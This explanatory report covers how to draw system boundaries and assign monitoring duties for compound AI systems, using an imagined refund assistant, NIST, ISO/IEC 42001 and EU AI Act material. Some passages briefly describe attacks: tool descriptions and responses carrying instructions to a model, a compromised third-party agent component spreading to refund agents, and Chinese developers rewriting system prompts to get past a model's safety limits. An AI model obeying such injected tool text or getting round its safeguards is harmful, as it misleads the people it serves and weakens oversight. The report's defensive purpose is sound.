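# System boundaries and monitoring duties for AI systems built from several models and external tools

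## What a compound AI system is, and which frameworks apply to it

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting parts, such as models, retrieval (a search that fetches records for the model to use), filters and tools, rather than through a single model call. One example is a customer-service assistant that looks up an order, checks on a parcel and pays out a refund. Different companies often own the parts. An AI lab may run the model and a payments company may move the money, while the firm whose name the customer sees may have written little more than the code that connects them.

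That split in ownership complicates two ordinary risk management tasks. An organisation has to state its system boundary, which separates what it treats as part of its AI system from the system's surroundings. It also has to settle who does the monitoring, meaning any measurement of the system after it enters real use. Standards bodies, security agencies and legislators have all published rules or advice relevant to these tasks, but their terms overlap and do not quite match.

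### Definitions

The term "compound AI system" spread from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an essay on the blog of the AI research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. The essay observed that developers were increasingly getting their best results from systems with several components, even though models kept improving. The text that AIhub republished a month later defines such a system as one that handles AI tasks using "multiple interacting components", which may be several calls to models, retrievers or external tools. It contrasts this with an AI model, which is a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

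Under this definition, the number of companies or different models involved doesn't matter. A program that sends one model the same question ten times and keeps the most common answer qualifies. The essay was about performance, however, and its definition doesn't specify which parts each organisation is responsible for. The definition is also separate from the legal term "AI system".

A component is any separately identifiable part of the system: a model, prompt, database, filter, tool, connector or sub-agent. A prompt counts as a component, although it is only text, because changing one sentence can alter the behaviour of everything downstream. Orchestration is the code and instructions that decide which component runs next and what it receives. In a simple system, a programmer fixes the order in advance, for example filter, search, model, then reply.

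An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. Part of the orchestration therefore happens while the system runs and can differ between two customers with the same complaint. Official definitions of an agent now include the parts around the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint publication of the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Larger agent systems contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates their interactions.

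*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a similar inventory: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It adds that some agents can create sub-agents for particular sub-tasks, so a complete list of components may be out of date within hours.

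An external tool is software or a service that the system calls and another organisation runs or supplies. A refund calculator that the retailer wrote for itself is a tool, but not an external one. (Zaharia and colleagues seem to use "external" more loosely, for anything outside the model.)

Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP is a common standard for finding and calling tools offered by other parties. The tool's owner runs a server. The agent's software connects to it and receives a list of each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool takes. The software gives the model this list. When the model calls a tool by name, the software forwards the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

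The arrangement means developers don't have to write a new connector for every service, but the model then acts partly on text that another company wrote and can change. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool can include almost any instructions to the model in its response.

### The refund assistant

Take an imaginary retailer whose assistant handles 10,000 refund cases a month. It has six main parts:

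- Model: a large language model that an AI lab hosts and the retailer calls over the internet.
- Safety filter: a small classifier on the retailer's own servers, which checks messages on the way in and emails on the way out.
- Order search: a search over the retailer's order records.
- Payments API: the programming interface through which a payments company returns money to a customer's card.
- Parcel tracking: a third-party tool, reached through MCP, that reports where a parcel is.
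- Email writer: a sub-agent that writes to customers, with its own instructions and its own calls to the hosted model.

The retailer also wrote the main prompt and the orchestration code, which are components too. Three of the six parts run on other companies' machines. The email writer is a mixed case because the retailer wrote its instructions and the lab's model generates the text.

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle never arrived and asks for a refund. If all goes well, handling the request takes ten steps.

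| Step | What runs | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety filter | The customer's message | The same message, with a pass |
| 2 | Model | Prompt, message, list of tools | A request to search the orders |
| 3 | Order search | The customer's account number | The order: kettle, £40, parcel number |
| 4 | Model | All of the above | A request to track the parcel |
| 5 | Parcel tracking | The parcel number | The status "lost in transit" |
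| 6 | Model | All of the above | A request to refund £40 |
| 7 | Payments API | Payment reference and amount | A confirmation |
| 8 | Model | All of the above | A note for the email writer |
| 9 | Email writer | The note | A draft email |
| 10 | Safety filter | The draft | The email, ready to send |

The model outputs text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The retailer's code reads that text, calls the search, tracking or payment tool it names, and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats as results accumulate. By step 6, the model is working from an order record and a parcel status that it cannot independently check.

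Suppose the retailer tests the model alone on a few hundred written cases and finds that it nearly always makes the right decision. The test covers only steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and only for the order records and parcel statuses that the testers typed in. It leaves out the other six steps and the nine handovers between steps, which together make up fifteen of the nineteen places where this request could go wrong.

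Such a test misses mundane failures in which the model behaves exactly as it did in the test. The tracking company's server may return yesterday's status for a parcel that arrived this morning, so the model makes a sound decision from outdated information. If the payments company's confirmation is lost, the orchestration code may send the request again, and the customer is paid twice, receiving £80 in total. The email writer's instructions may still give one day as the payment time, long after the payments company moved to five. The filter may also block an angry but legitimate message at step 1, so the case never reaches the model.

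The six agencies reach the same view on security grounds. They hold that agents need more thorough evaluation than language models do because agents act on their own in complex environments. They recommend repeating the evaluation with different tools, models and levels of access, and with and without other agents. In explaining why agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems, they also warn that a fault in one component can spread through the steps that follow.

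One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the retailer's case. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets and connects it to a third-party scheduling component that has broad access and received little review. An attacker takes over that component. The agent continues to rely on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but it does show a plausible way for a serious loss to occur even if the model makes no mistakes.

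Testing the model by itself is still useful because it takes few resources and is repeatable. If a model picks the wrong tool even when everything around it works, it is not worth connecting to a payments system.

### The main instruments

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 26 January 2023, is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It suits compound systems well enough, because NIST recognises that risks can arise from a system's interactions with other AI systems and from who operates it.

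The core of the framework consists of four functions:

- Govern: setting the policies, roles and lines of responsibility. For the refund assistant, this includes naming the person who answers for it.
- Map: establishing what a system is for, what it consists of and what could go wrong. The retailer would record here that it depends on a tracking company's data.
- Measure: testing and following those risks, for instance by counting wrong refunds.
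- Manage: deciding what to do about them, such as capping the amount the assistant may pay out without a human.

The Govern function applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management. The organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system and at particular stages of the system's life.

Version 1.0 of the framework is still the published text, but a revision is under way. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of this directly affects system boundaries, although the revision could alter other passages too. NIST has also been adding profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure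 profile.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and a business customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

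The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. It also applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market. Its duties depend on the system's risk class and the company's role, and they take effect in stages from February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems.

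NIST is still preparing a more technical instrument, a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. The *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The project had "AI" in its title until October 2026.

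### From AI to SI in US federal documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

The new term covers the same technology as the old one. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order reuses the US Code's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The refund assistant is an SI system in this sense, and so is a spam filter. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion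 among federal agencies* that outside the federal government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier publications keep their wording, which is why the AI Risk Management Framework still has its old name. Newer documents and some offices have changed theirs:

| Older name | Name since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
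| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
| NIST AI 100-2, on attacks against machine learning | NIST SP 2400-102 (draft) |
| NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |

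The second row is the easiest to miss because the document number changed along with the vocabulary. Hamin and colleagues (2026) present their November draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as a new edition that builds on the AI 100-2 series. NIST also applies the new wording to events from before the order. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting held in May, more than four months earlier.

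The two terms may not remain equivalent. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of SI, and Wiley Rein sees a risk that federal terminology will diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Federal usage is also uneven. Giella found a State Department page that introduces its subject as "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. Giella also found an Energy Department list of twelve projects, half of which have "AI" in their names. Anyone looking for federal guidance on agents therefore has to search under both terms.

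## Where a model ends and a system begins

The retailer did not train the language model in its refund assistant, and the AI lab that trained it does not control the retailer's prompt, filter or order records. The EU AI Act treats these roles separately. Article 16 sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Most of the Act's obligations apply to AI systems, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out, so much of the law does not apply to a tool that does not count as one.

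Splitting duties this way works only if people can tell the model from the system. Suppose the retailer rewrites its prompt and the assistant starts refunding parcels that did arrive. If it is unclear whether the retailer has changed the lab's model or only its own system, a regulator may pursue the wrong company, both companies may do the same paperwork, or neither may do it.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked at existing definitions to find the boundary between a model and a system. They first read documents from governments, intergovernmental bodies, standards organisations and NGOs, concentrating on the EU, the US and China up to October 2025, and collected more than 80 definitions. They then searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI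 model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37.

In the two reviews, researchers counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting. The shortage matters for the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining an AI model. The counts are approximate because the academic search covered only English, some ISO standards were behind paywalls, and the researchers often had to judge whether a passage was a definition or just a description.

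### The OECD wording and the EU AI Act

Most definitions of an AI system that regulators and standards bodies use derive from texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 expert report borrowed heavily from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. ISO and IEC drew on that report for their 2022 terminology standard, and NIST credits both the OECD and ISO for the definition in its risk framework. The EU's legislators settled on a definition close to the OECD's revised wording of 2024, which the OECD had written with the draft AI Act in mind.

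The OECD has changed how it uses the word "model". In 2019 a model was an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment", like the floor plan a warehouse robot consults. A separate element, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. When the OECD simplified its scheme in 2022, the text still described a model as a representation, but the new diagram put the model where the operational logic had been. By 2024 an OECD memorandum described a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences", and Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of a model in that document.

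They attribute the drift mainly to changes in the technology. A large language model, especially one fine-tuned into an assistant, is not obviously a model *of* anything, and it makes decisions that older designs left to other parts of the program. Some vagueness is acceptable in the OECD's memorandum because it expressly sets aside questions of liability, but a statute that uses the same terms to assign duties must be more precise.

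The OECD and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same way. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds in a second sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The Act includes both points in the definition itself, but under Article 3(1) a system only "may" adapt, so an assistant whose model never changes still qualifies.

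The law firm Reed Smith divides the article into seven elements in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, and notes that an element need not be present in both the building phase and the use phase. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count quantum computers, and even biological systems that can compute, as "machine-based". These readings help to decide whether the refund assistant is an AI system, which it almost certainly is, but not which of its parts make up the model.

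Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, comes closest in law to defining where a model ends and a system begins. It states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, "such as for example a user interface". This one example does not settle whether a prompt, a database or a filter also counts as such a component. The recital also lists an API among the ways to put a model on the market, which is how the lab supplies the retailer.

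The recital's position that a model alone is not a system is disputed. Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model with nothing added could be a system. Sun and colleagues agree with the recital, arguing that a model by itself cannot take input from an environment or act on it.

### A test based on trained parameters

Sun and colleagues propose two pairs of definitions. The conceptual pair stays close to the OECD: a model makes inferences and forms the reasoning or knowledge core of a system, and a system exchanges inputs and outputs with its surroundings. The operational pair is for practical use and covers only neural networks:

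- AI model: trained parameters and their architecture, understood as the specification needed to run them.
- AI system: one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any additional components.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the exact arrangement of calculations that uses them. Sun and colleagues count both as parts of a model. They started with three criteria drawn from the OECD's 2024 text: a part of a model is a core component for making inferences, it changes during training, and it usually stays fixed after deployment. They reduced these to two, requiring that the part be a component of the system and that it consist of trained parameters. Architecture fails the second criterion because developers design it rather than train it, but Sun and colleagues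 include it anyway because parameters can't produce anything without it.

The test gives these results for the usual hard cases:

| Item | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed in use |
| System prompt | System | It is text that the model receives as input |
| Retrieval database | System | It holds data, not trained parameters |
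| Temperature setting | System | It is an adjustable setting for how the model picks its next token |
| LoRA adapter | Model | It is a small set of trained parameters that adjusts a base model |
| Trained output filter | Unclear | It has trained parameters but works alongside the main model |
| Agent with memory and tools | System | It combines one or more models with other components |

Most of what the retailer wrote, including the main prompt, the email writer's instructions and the orchestration code, is therefore outside the lab's model. The retailer can transform the assistant's behaviour without changing the model. But if it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train an adapter on its past refund decisions, it would be modifying the model, however small the adapter file. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, and it leaves the original weights frozen and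 trains a small add-on. It is unclear from the definitions whether using it would also make the retailer the provider of a new model.

Sun and colleagues divide data in the same way. They assign training data to the model, because it shaped the parameters, and data that the software looks up at run time to the system. They apply this distinction to the Italian data protection authority's temporary restriction of ChatGPT in 2023. The authority acted against the service, but one of its main complaints concerned personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI made both the service and the model, but if another company had owned the service, the order would have applied to a company with no control over the training.

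In the US, a settlement between the civil liberties group ACLU and the facial recognition company Clearview AI made a similar distinction, restricting access to Clearview's database of faceprints but not to the recognition algorithm. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia took a stricter view of the faceprints, which they considered biometric data about identifiable people. Sun and colleagues' definitions make it clearer which object each authority was regulating, but the researchers don't claim that the definitions settle the dispute.

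The test is hard to apply consistently to trained filters. In their tables, Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" and "yes in some cases" to whether a filter is part of a model. Later, discussing the AI Act, they class output filters and guardrails as parts of the system and not of the model. The retailer's safety filter is a trained classifier, so it meets both conditions of the test, but under the later statement it would not be part of the model.

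One of their other rules may resolve this, although they don't apply it to filters. Several trained parts count as one model if they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it separately. They therefore treat an adapter as part of its base model, and a mixture-of-experts network, which routes each input to a few specialised sub-networks, as one model. The retailer's filter can run by itself, so under this rule it would be a second model within the system, and the retailer would be responsible for it as its developer. A classifier that reads the language model's internal calculations would be harder to place, because it can't run without that model.

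The test also identifies what lies outside the model more definitively than what lies inside the system. Sun and colleagues treat a retrieval database as a system component when a developer integrates it into the product, but their open questions include whether such data, or an agent's tools, might be external.

### The AlienChat case

In a criminal case in China, the developers of an application blamed the model it ran on. The two developers created AlienChat, a companion app in which users chatted with AI characters, in May 2023, but did not build the underlying model. Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they connected the app to language models from outside China without a security assessment or registration, and used popularity rankings and rewards to attract users.

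The two developers also wrote the system prompt, which included a line telling the model to expect "explicit sexual content", according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 (about 29%) contained obscene material. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half.

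The defence blamed the model. One developer's lawyer told the South China Morning Post that foreign models at the time were prone to sexual replies and that the start-up had not developed the base model. The lawyer said his client had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and more responsive to users' emotional needs. But the court found that the developers had written and modified the prompts to get around the model's ethical constraints.

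The appeal court in Shanghai upheld both sentences on 3 December 2026 but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating". 刘 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the authorities had disagreed over which of the two verbs to use since the investigation began. Prosecutors had charged the developers only with disseminating. The appeal court kept "producing", so the developers could not claim that they had only distributed what the model wrote.

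Sun and colleagues, writing before the final ruling, argue that their definitions lead to the same result. The developers had left the model unmodified and changed the parts around it. This is their own interpretation of the case, which the lawyers argued mainly over the wording of the criminal offence. Sun and colleagues claim only that clearer terms would help courts distinguish harmful design choices from tendencies already in the model. The maker of the foreign model was not a defendant, so the case did not test whether the maker shared the blame.

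Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had supplied a tool and had at most helped users, whom nobody had charged. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument in another case. The legal newspaper 法治日报 (2026) describes that case in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑*. Six people had built an app for sexual chat and images by rewriting system prompts and using other techniques to defeat a model's safety limits. They pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. All six received prison terms, ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

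The Yuyao judge also said that a generative model usually comes with content filters and is not in itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had "trained" it into one. As Sun and colleagues use the term, rewriting a prompt isn't training, but the judge's reasoning rests on who controlled the output, not on whether this counts as training. The retailer would be doing the equivalent if it wrote a prompt telling the model to refuse every claim under £20. The lab's weights would be unchanged, and the retailer would have a hard time blaming them.

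### From model cards to system cards

AI labs publish documents that describe what they have released, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. OpenAI called its document for GPT-3 a "Model Card" in 2020 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic used "Model Card" up to Claude 3.5 and "System Card" from Claude 3.7, released in 2025. Sun and colleagues connect the change to the products, which now often combine a model with safety filters, content moderation and a ready-made system prompt.

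A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it covers only a model or a larger system. Google DeepMind kept the name "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, although that card also covers "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Customers therefore have to find out which combination of parts the lab tested. If the lab tested the model with its own filter on, and a retailer calls the model through an API without that filter, the published results are for a different system from the one the retailer uses.

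EU rules give labs a reason to keep bundling. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. The accompanying Code of Practice lists input and output filters and staged access to an API among the suitable measures. A lab can therefore meet a duty for its model partly by adding components outside the model. Sun and colleagues see no contradiction in this because, in their view, a product that contains a model still carries the model provider's duties, whatever else it includes and whatever the lab calls it. They also support a proposal by Koen Holtman and their co-author Ze Shen Chin that the provider of a new model should state in its documentation exactly where the model ends.

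### Allocating duties by contract

A lawyer might object that the companies don't need a technical definition of "model". The lab and the retailer could agree in their contract who tests the filter, who investigates a wrong refund and who pays for it, and those clauses would work however either company defined the term.

Sun and colleagues accept much of this. They write that parties along the supply chain "can and should draw their own contractual lines", provided that an identifiable party carries each obligation. They value the boundary between model and system only because it helps prevent duties from going unassigned, and they would revise or abandon it if it no longer matched real differences in control. If a law needs to cover more than their narrow definition of a model, they want legislators to extend the law's scope openly and leave the technical meaning of "model" unchanged.

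A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A regulator must still use the Act's terms to decide who has duties under Article 53, and the AlienChat developers could not have transferred their criminal liability by contract to the company whose model they used. Contracts can also leave unclear where the model ends and the system begins. If the lab promises to monitor "the model" and the retailer's policy covers "our system", neither company may monitor a filter that the lab supplies and the retailer configures.

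## What AI risk frameworks ask an organisation to put in its scope statement

A contract clause about "our system" is unclear until the retailer has written down what the system includes. A scope statement records this, along with the system's boundary, purpose and dependencies. None of the main frameworks prescribes a form with that name, so an organisation has to assemble one from requests across NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and newer guidance on agents.

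### NIST's Map function

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the Map function into eighteen subcategories. Each describes an outcome, such as a documented purpose, and leaves the method open. An organisation may pick the subcategories that suit its needs, since NIST does not intend them as a checklist. NIST's reason for mapping is that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life cycle often can't see or control the other parts, and this reason applies well to the refund assistant.

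Map 1 covers purpose and context. Under Map 1.1, the organisation documents what the system is for, who will use it, where it will run, which laws apply and what assumptions the organisation has made. The retailer might assume, for instance, that customers write in English about orders from its own website. Map 1.5 adds the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the amount and type of risk it will accept.

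NIST's *Map*, the online Playbook's chapter on this function, also recommends recording the minimum functionality and asking whether something other than AI would do the job. A fixed rule that pays every claim under £50 once the courier has marked the parcel lost would have handled the £40 kettle claim without a language model. The chapter also includes a question about how well each component's output suits the setting.

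Map 2 covers how the system works. Under Map 2.1, an organisation describes the system's tasks and the methods that carry them out, such as classifiers, generative models and recommenders. The refund assistant combines a generative model, a classifier and a search, so it needs more than one label. Map 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. NIST refers here to the limits of the system, so the retailer should record that a parcel status may be a day old, even though this isn't a weakness of the model.

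In Map 3.3, NIST asks the organisation to specify a "targeted application scope", and it favours a narrow one. Its Playbook contrasts an open-ended chatbot on the public internet, whose risks are hard to map, with a chatbot that does one task, follows a fixed path and answers from templates. The refund assistant falls between the two because it has one job but chooses its own steps and writes its own emails. The Playbook suggests narrowing a system's use, for example by limiting the regions it serves, and advises involving legal and procurement staff.

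Application scope, which lists the jobs a system does, is easy to confuse with the system boundary, which lists its parts. The retailer could restrict the assistant to UK refunds without deciding whether the parcel-tracking tool is part of the system. It could also switch to a competing tracking company, and the application scope would stay the same.

In Map 4, NIST asks an organisation to work out the risks and benefits of every component, including third-party software and data. Map 4.1 calls for a documented way of mapping the technical and legal risks of those components, and Map 4.2 calls for documented controls on the components. The Playbook suggests that an organisation inventory the third-party material it needs to build and maintain the system, read the suppliers' audit reports and terms of service, and look for irregularities in their release schedules. For controls, it suggests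 keeping a list of approved software and applying the organisation's usual procurement, security and privacy checks.

The Playbook's examples of third-party material are hardware, open-source software, foundation models, proprietary software and various kinds of data. The list doesn't include live services run by another company, such as parcel tracking, but it ends in "etc.", and the retailer would be unwise to treat these services as out of scope. Such a service may also have no release schedule, and the tracking company can change the description of its MCP tool at any time.

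Govern 1.6 also calls for an inventory, but of whole AI systems. The email writer could belong on both lists. It is a component of the refund assistant, but if the marketing department starts using it for delivery notices, it may also need its own entry as a system. NIST doesn't specify when a shared component becomes a separate system.

Under Measure 2.4, an organisation monitors the behaviour of the system and its components "as identified in the map function", so the measure doesn't cover components left out of the map. If the retailer leaves out parcel tracking, it can fully comply with Measure 2.4 without ever checking whether the parcel statuses are current.

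### The Generative AI Profile and later US guidance

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) adds further actions to the framework's subcategories. It covers twelve risks, including "value chain and component integration", which concerns third-party parts whose origin or quality an organisation can't trace. It suggests that the inventory list the underlying foundation model, its version and how it is accessed. The retailer would therefore record which version of the lab's model it calls, and that it does so through an API.

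The profile also suggests that company policy define any inventory exemptions for generative AI embedded in ordinary application software. For example, the retailer's staff may use an email program that proposes replies. The profile lets the organisation set the terms of an exemption and offers no test for what to exclude.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) rates the profile as strong on risk actions across the life cycle and on continuous monitoring, but points out that it isn't a dedicated standard for agents. Organisations still have to design their own register of agents, means of enforcing policy and procedure for withdrawing an agent's access.

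By late 2026, NIST had not published a revised framework or a profile of it for agents. NIST plans to update the Playbook once it has finished the revision. Its work on agents has gone into other projects, including an AI Agent Standards Initiative that began in February 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said she expected an AI profile of a different document, the Cybersecurity Framework, "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

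NIST's (2026) November draft on adversarial machine learning, open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, but it isn't a guide to describing the agent an organisation runs. Another NIST draft, of templates for public-facing AI documentation, may provide a common format for part of that description. Its comment period closed on 16 September.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk management, the discipline banks use to check their models. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has a separate framework for bank examiners that does cover agents. Its first component is "defined purpose and permitted use", and another deals with third-party and vendor risk.

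### ISO/IEC 42001 and the scope of a management system

Under clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the organisation and its context, a company works out its role in relation to the AI systems it deals with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the examples of AI providers, which offer platforms, products or services; AI producers, such as developers; and AI customers, such as users.

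The retailer is a customer of the AI lab, the producer of the refund assistant, and arguably its provider too, because it offers the service to shoppers. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, which combines the ISO roles of producer and provider. A scope statement should therefore name the document that defines each role it uses.

Clause 4.3 covers the scope of the management system, not the boundary of a single AI system. Suppose the retailer seeks certification for customer service in its UK online business. The scope would include staff training, complaint records, management reviews and every AI system the department runs, such as the refund assistant and a chatbot for product questions. It would not define whether the parcel-tracking tool is part of the refund assistant.

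One AI system can also extend across several management systems. The refund assistant depends on the lab, the payments company and the retailer, and each could hold its own valid certificate. An auditor who visits only one of them might never examine what happens when a payment confirmation goes missing between two companies. The certificate on the retailer's website may cover only a department that has nothing to do with refunds, so anyone relying on it would need to check the scope printed on it.

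NIST has published a crosswalk, a table matching its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of the standard. It matches Map 3.3 to clauses including 4.3. This pairing could mislead a hurried reader, because Map 3.3 concerns what one system is for, while clause 4.3 concerns which of an organisation's activities the management system covers.

The standard's guidance on documenting resources is more useful for listing a system's parts. It covers data, tooling, computing and people, and NIST pairs it with Govern 1.6 and Map 2.1. NIST points to the standard's guidance on suppliers for controls on third-party components. A few of the crosswalk's labels conflict (section B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another), so a company preparing for an audit needs the standard itself.

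### The Berkeley profile for agents

In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues released the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. The profile adapts NIST's framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the profile in detail.

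The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 (no autonomy, with a human in direct control) to L5 (full autonomy, with users only observing). Agents at L4 and L5 need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, thorough activity logs and role-based permissions. Under the profile, businesses that buy agents are also expected to require disclosure of each agent's level.

The retailer would do better to record the refund assistant's level of autonomy for each action than to average the levels into one. If the assistant pays refunds of up to £100 without approval and passes larger ones to staff, employees are closer to observers when it refunds a £40 kettle, but they decide whether to refund a £600 television.

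Under the profile, organisations also write policies on which tools an agent may use, what it may decide and whether it may set its own goals. A list of tool names is not detailed enough. A payments API, for example, may let its caller take money as well as return it, so the retailer should record that the assistant may use it only to send refunds to the original card.

Tools can also create risks together that none of them creates alone. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley researchers hold that an agent's risk profile is more than the sum of its functions. Looking up a customer's address with the order search is harmless if the result stays inside the retailer, and the email writer can safely message anyone as long as the message contains nothing private. But an assistant with both tools can email one customer's address to another.

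The same reasoning applies to interactions between agents. An agent that passed its tests alone may still contribute to harm when it works with others, and one agent's error can become another's input. If the main model puts the wrong amount in its note at step 8, the email writer will confirm that amount to the customer. The scope statement should therefore record what the agents pass to each other and which tools each can use.

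PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile describes many existing AI management frameworks as predominantly "model-centric". According to the profile, these frameworks largely apply to agents but may be insufficient for tool access, communication between agents and differences in infrastructure, which require an organisation to account for the entire system.

This criticism applies less to NIST's 2023 framework, which at least has places for tools and sub-agents, since Map 4 covers components and Measure 2.4 covers monitoring them. It applies more to Berkeley's own earlier work. The updated *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changed its terms to reflect a greater focus on upstream models than on the systems built from them, and left agents for future versions.

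Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) agrees with the diagnosis but argues that the new profile has the same fault, partly because its controls assume that an organisation can define an agent's scope in advance.

### A scope statement for the refund assistant

The table below combines these requests into one document. Numbers beginning with B refer to guidance sections of ISO/IEC 42001, as listed in NIST's crosswalk.

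| Line | Entry for the refund assistant | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting | Decides refund claims from UK online customers, pays valid ones and emails the result; about 10,000 cases a month | Map 1.1 |
| Risk tolerance | At most 20 wrong refunds a month (0.2% of cases) | Map 1.5 |
| Methods and limits | A language model chooses steps, a classifier filters messages, a search fetches orders; the assistant cannot verify a parcel's location | Map 2.1 and 2.2 |
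| Application scope | Refunds to the original card; no exchanges, injury claims or legal complaints | Map 3.3 |
| Autonomy and oversight | Pays up to £100 alone; staff approve larger refunds | Map 3.5; Berkeley profile |
| Own components | Main prompt, orchestration code, safety filter, order search, email writer's instructions | Map 4; ISO/IEC 42001, B.4.2 |
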